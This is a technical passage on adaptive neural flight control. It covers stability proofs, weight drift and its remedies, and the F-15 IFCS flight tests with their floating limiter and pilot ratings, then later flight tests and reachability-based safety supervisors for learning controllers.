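The proof assumes that the strength of the controller's commands is known, but damage may change it. The network can treat the difference as part of the unknown term, but this term then depends on the command, which itself depends on the network's estimate of the term. According to the survey *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), such a design requires a contraction assumption, meaning that a change in the command must cause a smaller change in the unknown term. The assumption holds if commands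 have half their expected effect, as pitch commands did with a frozen stabilator, but fails if commands act in reverse.

The proof also treats time as continuous, but a computer updates the weights in steps. A rough calculation for one feature φ and short steps of length dt suggests that the loop is stable only if γφ²dt is less than k. With k = 2 and φ = 1, γ must stay below 160 at the F-15's 80 updates a second, and below 40 at 20 updates a second.

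### How weights drift while tracking looks good

No finite set of features represents a real machine exactly. Suppose f(x) = w*·φ(x) + ε, where the modelling error ε is never larger than ε̄ in either direction. Then

V̇ = −ke² + eε ≤ −|e|(k|e| − ε̄),

and V is certain to fall only while |e| exceeds ε̄/k. With a modelling error of up to 0.2 and k = 2, this threshold is 0.1.

The flight-control survey derives the same expression and concludes that the tracking error stays bounded. That conclusion needs a separate limit on the weights, because V can rise whenever |e| is below 0.1, and the increase may come from the weight error.

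For example, suppose a controller with k = 2 and γ = 10 has to hold x at 0 against a steady push of 0.2. Its only feature is x itself, which cannot represent a constant push, so the best weight is 0. The learning rule is ẇ = 10x², which is never negative, so the weight can only grow. The tracking error settles near 0.2/(2 + w), so it shrinks as the weight grows. After ten minutes the weight is 7.0 and the error has fallen from 0.1 to 0.022. After an hour the weight is 14.3 and the error is 0.012.

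The tracking error shrinks steadily, so an engineer who watches only that error would miss that the controller now reacts to it eight times as strongly as it did at the start. If commands have a 0.1-second delay, the loop becomes unstable when 2 + w passes 15.7, after about 54 minutes. The oscillations then increase x², which makes the weight grow even faster.

Tiwari used a program to search for proofs about a model of a neural flight controller similar to the F-15's Generation II. It found a proof that if the network's approximation error never exceeds 1, the tracking error always returns to 1 or less, regardless of the damage, the features or the starting weights. But the approximation error depends on the network's current weights, so the proof assumes that learning keeps them good enough. A separate analysis showed that the weights stay bounded if both the damage and the features are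 constant. Tiwari calls the assumption of constant features strong. The features depend on the aircraft's motion and commands, which change throughout a flight.

### What varied data contribute

Even with a perfect model, a small tracking error doesn't mean that the weights are correct. Suppose f(x) = 1 + 3x and the features are 1 and x, so the correct weights are (1, 3). While the machine holds x at 2, f is 7, which gives the learner only one equation for two weights. The weights (7, 0) and (−1, 4) also give 7, so with either pair the tracking error is zero and learning stops. A reading at a second value of x would rule out both pairs.

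The general form of this requirement is *persistent excitation*. In every time window of some fixed length, the features must vary enough to reveal an error in any combination of weights. Formally, the matrix ∫φφᵀdt over each window must exceed a fixed positive multiple of the identity matrix. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (Patil, 2026) shows that, if the noise is Gaussian, this matrix also measures how much statistical information the data contain about the weights. Good tracking doesn't require persistent excitation, but convergence to the correct weights generally requires sufficiently varied data.

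Steady flight provides little variety, and manoeuvres flown only to provide it disturb the task. *Concurrent learning* avoids this by storing informative data and continuing to train on them. With stored features φᵢ and a training strength c, the Lyapunov function falls at the rate

V̇ = −ke² − c Σ(φᵢ·w̃)².

If the stored data are varied enough, the sum is positive for every possible weight error, so V keeps falling until the weights are correct. In the example, one stored reading at x = 0 and one at x = 2 are enough. However, the stored data must also match the machine's current behaviour. After a control surface breaks, readings from before the failure pull the weights towards values that were correct for the undamaged aircraft.

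*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) uses a simulation with known correct weights to measure how much the variety of the data matters. The weight error shrank to 27 percent of its starting value in the directions that the data covered, but only to about 80 percent over all directions.

### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Since varied data may be unavailable, engineers also limit the weights directly. There are three common ways to do this.

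A *dead zone*, like the one on the F-15, stops learning while the tracking error is small. If its threshold is at least ε̄/k, the weights move only while V is falling, so they can't drift. However, the controller never learns to remove errors below the threshold. To set the threshold, the engineer also needs to know how large the modelling error can be. If the push in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.2, a dead zone of 0.1 would let the weight drift to 1 before learning stopped.

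*Leakage*, also known as sigma modification, constantly pulls the weights towards zero:

ẇ = γ(eφ − σw).

*Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) warns that a persistent modelling error may make the weights grow without limit, and proves that any positive amount of leakage keeps them bounded in its controller. But leakage also pulls correct weights toward zero. Suppose f is always 5 and the only feature is the constant 1. Without leakage, the weight reaches 5 and the tracking error reaches zero. With k = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight settles at 4.17 and the tracking error stays at 0.42.

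Leakage causes forgetting too. With γ = 10 and σ = 0.01, a weight loses half its value every seven seconds while its feature is zero. A damaged aircraft's controller could lose its roll correction during level flight and have to relearn it. A variant called *e-modification* multiplies the leakage by the size of the tracking error, so the weights decay more slowly as tracking improves.

*Projection* keeps the weights inside a region chosen in advance, though they can still drift within it. When an update would take them across the boundary, the rule removes the outward part of the step. This can't increase V as long as the correct weights lie inside the region. If damage moves the correct weights outside it, the controller can't reach them.

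The table applies each remedy to the steady push of 0.2, with γ = 10.

| Learning rule | Weight after an hour (best is 0) | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 14.3 | 0.012 |
| Projection, limit of 5 | 5.0 | 0.029 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.077 |
| Dead zone, threshold of 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |

In this example, better tracking comes with a worse weight, so an engineer who tuned the controller by tracking error alone would choose no protection. None of the remedies makes the observations more informative, either. Patil explains that leakage selects among weights that fit the data equally well, and projection rules some of them out.

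### Deep networks that learn in every layer

The basic proof requires an output that is a weighted sum of fixed features. The F-15's Generation II networks had this form, but deep networks don't, because changing the weights of one layer changes the features that later layers receive. Recent methods approximate the network near its current weights by a straight line:

Φ(x, w*) − Φ(x, w) = J·w̃ + r.

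Φ is the network's output, J contains the derivative of the output with respect to every weight, and r is the remainder. J replaces the features in the learning rule, which usually includes leakage, projection or both. The proof then continues as before, with r as an additional modelling error.

Because r grows with the square of the weight error, it is small near the correct weights and may be large far from them. Many of the guarantees are therefore local. They apply if the tracking and weight errors start inside a certain set, similar to the region of attraction of an ordinary control system. The errors then stay below a limit but need not shrink to zero.

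*Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives such a rule for every layer of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer uses the last 20 states, targets and tracking errors to estimate the unknown part of the machine's motion, and it needs no training before use. Because the proof covers random disturbances, it limits the errors only with a certain probability. Part of the permitted failure probability doesn't fade with time, so the guarantee never approaches certainty.

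Akbari and colleagues flew the controller on a quadrotor in a figure of eight for 240 seconds. The tracking error peaked at about 1.5 metres, fell within about ten seconds to between 0.1 and 0.3 metres, and had a root mean square of 0.2175 metres over the whole flight. The transformer sent velocity commands of at most 1.8 metres per second to a conventional autopilot. They made no comparison flight without the transformer, so the result doesn't show how much of the tracking was due to learning.

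The flight is also weak evidence for the theorem, because the controller probably did not meet the conditions of the proof, even though it worked. The proof requires the leakage to outweigh the remainder, and the leakage factor in flight was only one millionth. With that factor and the other published settings, the leakage could outweigh the remainder only if the network were almost exactly linear in its weights, which is very unlikely for a transformer.

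Patil reports a similar gap for a method that learns a model of a machine from stored stretches of motion. His conditions on leakage and learning speed assume the worst case, and his simulated learners stayed stable with settings well below the required values. Engineers who tune such a learner for performance may therefore leave the range the proof covers without seeing any instability.

In *LyLA-Therm*, Akbari, Patil and Dixon (2025) add random noise to the weights so that the learner explores more widely, and reduce the noise as the errors fall. They prove that the errors stay bounded with a certain probability. In simulations of a system with five state variables, their method lowered the tracking error by about 20 percent compared with the same kind of network without noise. Its estimates of the unknown function improved by only 7 to 11 percent at points away from the path the system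 had followed.

Updating every layer takes more computing time than updating one, and can erase what the network learned before use. In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) update a single layer. Before use, they disturb each layer slightly in simulated failures and choose the one whose changes reduce the tracking error most. In a simulated spacecraft whose reaction wheels lost 50 and 75 percent of their effect, updating the fourth of six layers gave a smaller error than updating the first, the fifth or none. Their proof assumes the remainder is bounded, but the remainder grows with the weight error, which the proof is supposed to bound. Their learning rule also has no projection to limit the weight error.

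| Work | What learns | What the proof limits | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbari and colleagues, transformer | Every layer | Tracking and weight errors, with a certain probability | One quadrotor flight |
| Akbari and colleagues, added noise | Every layer | Tracking and weight errors, with a certain probability | Simulation |
| Patil, stored motion | A model of the machine | Weight error, if the machine's motion is already bounded | Simulation |
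| Taheri and colleagues, one layer | One layer of six | Tracking and weight errors, if the remainder is bounded | Simulation |

### Monitoring the learning during flight

If no proof covers a learner's current conditions, a monitor can compute a Lyapunov-like quantity during use and check whether it falls. Liu and colleagues built such a monitor for the F-15's Generation I network and suggested switching the monitor off in flight conditions that a proof had already shown to be safe.

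That network, the Dynamic Cell Structure, is a self-organising map. It represents the data as a set of connected nodes, each standing for a region of similar data. One learning rule moves the nodes nearest a new data point towards it, and another strengthens the connection between the two nearest nodes. The network can also add nodes. Its structure should gradually resemble that of the data more closely.

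The monitor compares distances within the network with distances in the data. For example, suppose a network with nodes at 0 and 1 suddenly receives readings of 5. The nearest node is 4 away. If each update moves that node halfway to the reading, the distance falls to 2, 1 and 0.5, and such a measure returns towards zero. The measure stays high if the readings keep jumping or the node overshoots.

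Liu and colleagues used four measures because the network's two learning rules can fail in different ways, and because each measure reacted more strongly to some data than to others. Four graphs were also easier to follow than several dozen quantities. They tested the monitor on one of the system's five networks, using the same simulated stabilator and aileron failures that they used to test their novelty detector.

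The measures showed no large spikes before the stabilator failure. They spiked when each failure began and then fell towards zero as the network adapted, within about 50 frames for the stabilator and more slowly for the aileron.

The spike means that the network doesn't yet represent the new data, but learning may still be stable, since a healthy network also needs to change a lot after a failure. A monitor has to wait to see what happens next before it can tell a healthy network from an unstable one. A 50-frame limit, based on the stabilator failure, might trigger an alarm during the aileron failure while the network was still adapting normally. A longer limit would give an unstable network more time to affect the controls.

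The learning converged in both tests, so they show that the measures follow successful adaptation, but not how reliably or quickly the measures would detect a diverging network. A falling measure is also weaker evidence of stability than a proof, because it depends only on the data received so far.

### Confidence when learning is buffered

The four measures suit a network that trains on a new data point in every control cycle. The F-15 network could also collect data in a buffer and train on it all at once. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* concludes that stability monitors would not work well in this mode, because they are designed to catch rapid changes from one cycle to the next.

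For buffered learning, it proposes a *validity index*, a measure of confidence in each of the network's outputs. The controller can then treat outputs differently even if they come from the same weights, whereas a stability measure gives only an overall picture of the learning.

A simple index of this kind could use the errors near each node. Suppose the buffer contains 100 points near one node and four near another, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 near both. If the points are independent, the average error is uncertain by 0.1/√100 = 0.01 near the first node and by 0.1/√4 = 0.05 near the second. The controller could then use the network's outputs in full near the first node and rely on them less near the second.

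Such an index measures how well the buffered data support an output, but not whether the data are correct. If a faulty sensor fills the buffer with consistent readings, the errors are small and the confidence is high.

### Learning that settles on the wrong answer

Convergence means the weights have stopped changing much, which happens whenever the learner has no more error to correct. A network can converge even if a sensor always reads 10 percent low, because it can learn the false relation as smoothly as the true one. All four F-15 measures could then return to zero.

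Tiwari found a more extreme case in recursive least squares, a standard method for estimating unknown parameters from a stream of readings. The estimate starts at zero, and the correct parameters also give an output of zero for every reading. The starting estimate therefore predicts every output perfectly and never changes, even though it is off by 100 percent. When Tiwari added random variations of 0.1 percent to the readings, the estimate was still off by about 10 percent after 10,000 updates. The flight-control models in the study fed the estimator almost exactly this kind of data.

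Learning may also be stable without improving the model's predictions. Patil tested his method on a simulated acrobot, a swinging arm with two links, and measured how well the learned model predicted motion it had not trained on. With noise-free data, the median error was 1.52 before learning and 1.55 after. On a simulated pendulum, the same method reduced the error from 2.16 to 0.035. This difference is visible in a check on separate data but not in a bound on the weight error.

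Wrong weights may cause prediction errors only when conditions change. In the earlier example, the weights (7, 0) predict f correctly as long as x stays at 2. If the target then moves to 4, the true value of f rises to 13, but the controller still predicts 7. With γ = 10, V starts at 45/20 = 2.25, so the proof guarantees that the tracking error will never exceed 2.12. That bound is too loose to rule out a collision if the machine would hit a wall at an error of 1.

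## Limiting the authority of a learning controller: the F-15 flight tests

The F-15's second-generation controller had a Lyapunov proof that bounded its tracking error and its weights. Such a proof does not protect against a programming error or a broken processor, so NASA's engineers also limited what a wrong command from the networks could do to the aircraft.

Larson and colleagues write that running the networks on a single-channel processor simplified the hardware and software but added risk. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS*, calls the result a "limited authority system". The learning software was Class B, a less demanding class than the control laws' Class A, and the four-channel flight computers applied limits to its commands before they could move a control surface.

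### How the floating limiter works

A fixed limit on the networks' commands would have to be tight to stop a hardover. But a frozen stabilator also calls for a large, sustained command, because the remaining surfaces have to hold the aircraft level. Larson and colleagues separated the two by how fast the command moves in one direction. Their *floating limiter* handles pitch, roll and yaw separately:

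1. When the pilot engages the networks, the limiter places a band around each network's command, which is an angular acceleration.
2. Inside the band, the command can change as fast as the actuators can move.
3. The band keeps re-centring itself on the command, but no faster than a set drift rate.
4. A command that outruns the band stops at its edge, and from then on can grow only at the drift rate. The limiter tells the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
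5. If the command stays at the edge too long, the flight computers disengage the network and return to the conventional control laws.
6. A command that crosses a fixed outer limit causes immediate disengagement.

The settings for a stabilator frozen at its trim position were as follows.

| Setting | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the band (degrees/s²) | 52 | 200 |
| Outer limit (degrees/s²) | 300 | 775 |
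| Drift rate before the failure (degrees/s³) | 1 | 1 |
| Drift rate during the transition (degrees/s³) | 50 | 150 |
| Drift rate afterwards (degrees/s³) | 90 | 500 |
| Time allowed at the edge (s) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

If the pitch band extends 52 degrees/s² on either side of its centre, and a fault sends the pitch command to its maximum before any failure, the limiter passes about 52 degrees/s² for a tenth of a second and then disengages the network. An aircraft that followed this command exactly would gain a pitch rate of only about 5 degrees per second.

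A useful correction has to grow slowly enough to avoid reaching the edge of the band. The band takes 90 seconds to move by 90 degrees/s² at the drift rate used before a failure, but one second at the final rate. The network therefore has almost no room for a large steady command while the aircraft is healthy, and plenty once a failure has settled.

The drift rates also depended on the type and size of the failure. The engineers could set them this way because the pilot selected each simulated failure from a cockpit menu, whereas real damage would not be identified in advance. Bomben and colleagues present the networks' ability to work without information about the failure as a strength of the design, but the limiter, as tuned for these tests, did need that information.

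### Other limits, and tests with simulated faults

Besides capping the weights, the engineers fixed the learning rates before each test. They restricted flights to altitudes of 15,000 to 35,000 feet and speeds below Mach 0.95, and tested mild failures before severe ones. The pilot could disengage the system in three ways. Engaging it with a failure took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room cleared and verified each selection.

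The pilots also required that disengagement change vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g and sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g. To check this, the engineers simulated each demanding manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They did not fly a test condition if the simulated load exceeded 80 percent of the design limit, unless it fell below that level in further runs with recorded pilot inputs.

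The floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g in the simulated pitch hardover that had reached about 10.5 g under the original monitor. With the stabilator frozen at trim, it reduced the peak from 8.5 g to about 2.5 g. Level flight is 1 g, so a 2.5 g peak is a change of 1.5 g, which is within the pilots' limit. With a destabilised aircraft, the peak fell from 11 g to about 2.5 g. The load on the forward fuselage in that case exceeded 200 percent of the design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80 percent with it.

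### The frozen stabilator

Two pilots tested the system in 2006 at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They flew in formation with another aircraft and tracked an F-18 through a 3 g turn. After each task they gave a rating on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3. The project aimed for adaptation to improve a damaged aircraft's rating by one level.

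The table shows the ratings for holding a precise position in formation. Both pilots gave the healthy aircraft a 2. With the networks on, Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately.

| Left stabilator frozen | Pilot A, off | Pilot A, on | Pilot B, off | Pilot B, on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

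The networks brought no consistent improvement, and for Pilot B they made the roll response much worse. He experienced *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft swinging.

Pilot A's ratings for the first failure show that the pilots were learning too. On his first attempt, with the networks off, he reported a "real huge PIO tendency" and gave a 5. A fault in a control channel then ended the flight before he could try the networks. On a later flight he rated the same failure a 3 both with the networks off and with them on. Bomben and colleagues count the change from 5 to 3 as a marked improvement from the networks, but the comparison within the later flight shows none. They suggest using guest pilots, who would face the severe failures without first getting used to mild ones.

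Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain part of this learning by noting that the pilots unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This made the aircraft easier to fly, but it also made pitch and roll rise and fall together, which could affect how the networks adjusted their weights.

To find the cause of the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the final weights from each flight into a linear model of the aircraft. In the 2-degree case, most of the odd roll response came from one weight of 0.33, which fed the roll command into the pitch network. Setting it to zero restored a normal roll response, but the aircraft then pitched more when the pilot rolled. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 could have fixed the problem with no apparent drawback. That weight hardly changed because the dead zone, which the engineers had sized on a healthy aircraft,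 removed every roll error in the formation task, even during the oscillation.

A weight in the pitch network also reached its limit of −0.5 in most of the formation flights, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think a higher limit might have improved pitch tracking. In both cases, a safeguard on the learning held back a correction that could have helped the damaged aircraft.

The adaptation helped in some flights. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish, and the weights measured in flight reduced the unwanted roll by about 30 percent near the aircraft's natural frequency.

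The 3 g turn also gave mixed results. With the stabilator at trim, Pilot A's rating for moving the gunsight onto the target improved from 5 to 3. But Pilot B's rating for pitch oscillation rose from 2 to 5, indicating a stronger tendency to oscillate. Bomben and colleagues concluded that the networks relieved some of the coupling between pitch and roll but made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch.

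### The canard failure

The other test changed the aircraft's stability. The modified F-15 had canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing, which the flight computers moved according to the angle of attack. The engineers multiplied this response by a factor, normally 1. Lower factors, including negative ones, made the aircraft less stable in pitch.

In the first tests, the largest change was a factor of −0.5. With the networks on, Pilot A's rating for precise formation flight improved from 3 to 2 and Pilot B's from 4 to 2. Pilot A's oscillation rating improved from 4 to 1, the same as for the healthy aircraft. However, Pilot B found repositioning the aircraft slightly harder, and in the 3 g turn he thought the networks made roll control worse.

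The failure was milder in flight than in the simulator, so the networks had less to correct than planned. The engineers changed the software to allow larger factors. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how close the aircraft then came to instability. The pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and Bosworth calculated the stability margins from the aircraft's response.

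The table converts his margins into how much of the control loop's gain (the strength of its response to an error) the aircraft could lose before becoming unstable, and how much extra delay it could tolerate.

| Canard factor | Tolerable loss of gain, off | On | Tolerable extra delay, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
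| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 0.12 s | not flown |

The clearest benefit of adaptation in the F-15 flights was that the aircraft could tolerate a greater loss of gain. At a factor of −1.5, the networks more than doubled the tolerable loss. They made the controller respond more strongly, which is also why the aircraft tolerated slightly less delay than before at the two mildest settings.

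However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated the stick test at −1.5 without resetting the networks, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its gain rose again. Bosworth warns that the higher gain reduces the margin at high frequencies and could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule received only the tracking error, so it would not respond to a shrinking margin until oscillations began.

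Pilots do not normally move the stick so rapidly, but Bosworth notes that gusts or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might affect the weights in the same way. Pilots had not yet rated the aircraft at these larger settings, so the results show better stability margins but do not show whether handling improved.

### What the later version changed

The engineers then built an improved version, Generation 2a. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, compares it with the earlier one. The engineers traced much of the earlier version's trouble to one of the inputs. Each network had received the output of the conventional feedback loop, which comes from the same error as the learning signal. That output and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the weight on the input tended to grow in one direction.

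Delay made this worse, because a command took four or five time steps, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to travel between the network's processor and the flight computer. Every pilot input produced an error that no weight could remove. The weight grew and the aircraft began to oscillate, which produced more error for the network to learn from.

Generation 2a removed this input and made four other changes:

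- One dead zone per axis replaced the previous 23, which had let some weights learn while others in the same network stood still. The new roll dead zone ignored errors below 2 degrees per second.
- The yaw network learned from the sideslip angle, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side.
- Learning slowed during large commands. The learning speed G became G/(1 + BᵀRB), where B holds the inputs and R sets their importance. If BᵀRB is 3, the network learns at a quarter of its normal speed.
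- The weights decayed slightly at every step, much like the leakage described in the previous section.

With the stabilator frozen at trim, the pilots' average rating for precise formation flight was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original networks and 3 with Generation 2a. In a manoeuvre that banked the aircraft from side to side, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation and 7 with Generation 2a. The original networks did no better than no adaptation.

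The ratings are weak evidence because there were so few, and Burken and colleagues say a definitive result would need more. The smaller error is stronger evidence, although the pilots could not repeat their inputs exactly. Generation 2a also sent much larger roll commands than the original network. Better network inputs and learning rules let it use more of the authority it already had.

Larson and colleagues replayed the pilot's recorded inputs from a Generation 2a flight in the simulator, and the simulated motion matched the aircraft's very well. But in a piloted simulation of a healthy aircraft, four of the yaw weights grew throughout each test. They remained small and had little effect, but the new version had not entirely stopped the weights from drifting.

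### What the safeguard achieved

The limiter allowed NASA to fly experimental learning software on a crewed aircraft without first proving that every command would be correct. It did not need to identify the cause of an error, so it responded the same way whether a programming fault, a broken processor or a badly trained weight drove the command too far in one direction.

In flight, the limiter caused no needless disengagements during normal piloting and a few during aggressive flying. Bosworth's slides attribute every safety disengagement to very aggressive pilot inputs. The flights are good evidence that the limiter rarely interfered. They didn't test it against a real fault in the networks, so the evidence that it would prevent damage comes from the simulator.

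It also did not prevent the pilot-induced oscillations, because its band allowed fast movement in both directions and stopped only a command that kept moving in one direction. An oscillating command can stay inside such a band indefinitely, even if the aircraft is hard to fly.

The limiter can also block a correction that the aircraft needs. After severe damage, the right command might be large, sudden and sustained, which is also what a hardover looks like. A wider or faster-moving band would let this correction through, but it would also let through more of a faulty command. In the simulator, the limiter's premature disengagements came during the largest failures, which require the most adaptation.

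Disengagement was safer in these tests than it would be after real damage. The failures were simulated, so switching to the conventional control laws gave the pilot a fully working aircraft again. After real damage, the same switch would leave the pilot flying a damaged aircraft with control laws designed for an undamaged one.

The project also needed a great deal of tuning, which the engineers did in a simulator against failures they had chosen. Bomben and colleagues write that this contradicts the promise of robustness to unforeseen failures. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, the unpredictable behaviour seen in the programme led NASA to start a new project in 2009 to design adaptive controllers that are simpler and easier to verify.

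### Flight tests since the F-15

The German Aerospace Center and two Dutch partners, Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, worked with a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, describe how they cleared and flew a controller that starts with no model of the aircraft. (Delft operates the jet jointly with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre.)

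For the first 20 seconds, the controller moves the control surfaces in a set pattern and fits a simple local model to the aircraft's response. It then estimates the future penalty for tracking errors and control movements, and chooses the movements that reduce it. In the early flights, the controller learned in stages and then froze its parameters. Later, it kept learning throughout the manoeuvre.

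Before the flights, Konatala and colleagues used a search program to find the combination of changes to the aircraft that produced the worst tracking, and tuned the controller for that case. The search varied the effect of the control surfaces by up to 10 percent, a modest range compared with the F-15's frozen stabilator, which halved the effect of a pitch command. The team had also planned to test the controller on its real computer with a simulated aircraft, but the model for that test was unavailable.

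| Flights | Trials | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | 13 | 12 |
| December 2023 | 15 | 13 |

In two of the November 2022 failures, the controller had learned an inverted model, and in one of these its commands were inverted too. A controller in this state pushes the aircraft away from its target. Konatala and colleagues attribute two later problems, one of them a failed trial, to a learning phase that was too short.

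The researchers used the landing gear and flaps as a safe substitute for damage, since lowering them changes how the aircraft flies. When the crew lowered the gear or extended the flaps to 15 degrees while the controller was learning, it handled the change. It failed in both trials in which the crew extended the flaps further, to 40 degrees. When the crew set the flaps to 40 degrees before the trial, the controller succeeded with slight oscillations, so it could learn to fly in this configuration but not reliably adapt during the change.

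A success meant only that the response met the design specifications for that trial, and two of the successful trials had an oscillatory response. Konatala and colleagues did not verify the controller's fault tolerance, response to turbulence or handling by pilots. The much older F-15 flights are therefore still the more direct test of adaptation to a failure with a pilot in control.

Several newer adaptive controllers have only simulation results. *Control Allocation with Adaptive Augmentation for Aerodynamic Optimization* (2026) simulates an aircraft with shape-changing wings, and the controller's adaptive parameters stayed bounded. *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities* (2026) reports Level 1 flight qualities under simulated gusts, turbulence and weakened actuators. Akbari and colleagues' quadrotor learned in flight, but it carried no pilot.

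Another option is to learn between flights. In *A Data-Driven Algorithm for Model-Free Control Synthesis* (2026), a pilot flew an aircraft by hand for 120 seconds with all stabilisation off. The engineers computed a controller from the recorded data and flew it in a second test, where it followed roll commands closely. Engineers can inspect the controller before it flies because it is already fixed, but it can't respond to damage during the flight. The data also have to come from flight conditions similar to those the controller will fly in.

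Safety limiters have advanced separately from learning controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes September 2024 flight tests of a limiter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The limiter computes vertical acceleration and roll rate commands that keep the aircraft within several safety constraints. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately pushed against the limits. The X-62 limiter uses the aircraft's state to determine which commands are safe, whereas the F-15's floating limiter restricts how a network's command may change.

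## Computing the states from which failure can still be avoided

A command that is harmless when an aircraft is at altitude can cause a crash near the ground. To tell the two cases apart, a controller needs a description of the safe set, the states from which it can still avoid failure.

For example, a car approaching a wall can still stop in time if it is at least v²/(2b) away, where v is its speed and b is its braking deceleration. At 10 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that distance is 10 metres. If engineers know only that braking lies between 3 and 5 m/s², they have to plan for 3, and the distance rises to 16.7 metres. If test stops narrow the range to between 4 and 5 m/s², the distance falls to 12.5 metres.

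| Assumed braking | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Highest safe speed 15 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 m/s² | 10 m | 12.2 m/s |
| Between 3 and 5 m/s² | 16.7 m | 9.5 m/s |
| Between 4 and 5 m/s² | 12.5 m | 11.0 m/s |

A car moving at 10 m/s towards a wall 15 metres away is outside the safe set computed from the wider range but inside the one computed from the narrower range. Learning enlarges the computed set but doesn't change the true set, which depends only on the brakes and the road.

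The guarantee holds only if the true braking lies within the assumed range. On an icy patch where braking is 1 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. If it starts to brake 12.5 metres from the wall, it hits it at 8.7 m/s. With the more cautious range, it would start to brake at 16.7 metres and still hit the wall at 8.2 m/s, only slightly slower.

### Working backwards from failure

The car needs only a short formula because full braking is always its best response. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes safe sets for machines with many possible controls and disturbances. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe the calculation as a game between two players. The controller steers the machine away from the failure states, and the disturbance, which can represent wind, another vehicle or an error in the model, pushes it towards them. Real wind doesn't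 react to the controls, but a controller that can handle the worst possible gust can handle the others.

The calculation starts with a function l(x) that measures how far the state x is from failure and is negative in a failure state. The *value function* V(x) is the lowest value that l will ever reach from x if the controller acts to maximize this lowest value and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The safe set consists of all states where V(x) is at least 0.

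For the car with braking between 3 and 5 m/s², V = d − v²/6, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the car's speed. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, V is 3.3 metres, so the car can stop that far short of the wall even with the weakest brakes.

For more complicated machines, a computer sets V equal to l at every point of a grid of states, then works backwards in small time steps until the values stop changing. The result satisfies

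min{ l(x) − V(x), max_u min_d ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d) } = 0,

where u is the control, d is now the disturbance, and f is the rate at which the state changes. The product ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes. According to the equation, some control can always keep V from falling, whatever the disturbance does within its assumed range.

For the car under full braking, V changes at the rate v(b/3 − 1). At a speed of 10 m/s, V stays constant if b is 3 and rises at 6.7 m/s if b is 5. On the ice, it falls at 6.7 m/s. If V falls while the car is braking as hard as it can, that is direct evidence that the assumed range of b is wrong.

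The value function also gives a rule for supervising a learning controller. As long as V is positive, the learner may issue any command. When V reaches 0, the supervisor replaces the learner's command with the one that raises V most in the worst case. A real system has to act slightly earlier because it checks V only at intervals. At ten checks a second, a car moving at 10 m/s travels a metre between checks. Unlike the Lyapunov proofs for learning rules, this rule does not depend on how the learner's weights change, so the learner can be a network of any design.

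### Learning the range of the disturbance

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) presents a supervisor of this kind that learns the range of the disturbance from data. The supervisor starts with an approximate model of the machine and treats everything the model leaves out as an unknown disturbance d(x) that depends on the state x. After each measurement, the difference between the observed and predicted acceleration gives a noisy estimate of d at that state.

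A *Gaussian process* uses these readings to estimate the disturbance at every other state, assuming that nearby states have similar disturbances. Each estimate consists of an average and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and large far from them. Fisac and colleagues use the 95 percent interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, as the disturbance range in the reachability calculation. As data accumulate, the intervals usually narrow and the safe set grows.

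The 95 percent applies to each state separately, so the true disturbance will probably fall outside its interval somewhere. Fisac and colleagues prove that the machine can still be kept safe if the intervals are correct at all states that share one value of V, as long as that value lies between 0 and the machine's present value. In the car example, if the braking range is correct wherever V equals 2 and the supervisor starts to brake at that point, the car will always keep 2 metres in reserve, so ice in the last 2 metres before the wall does no harm.

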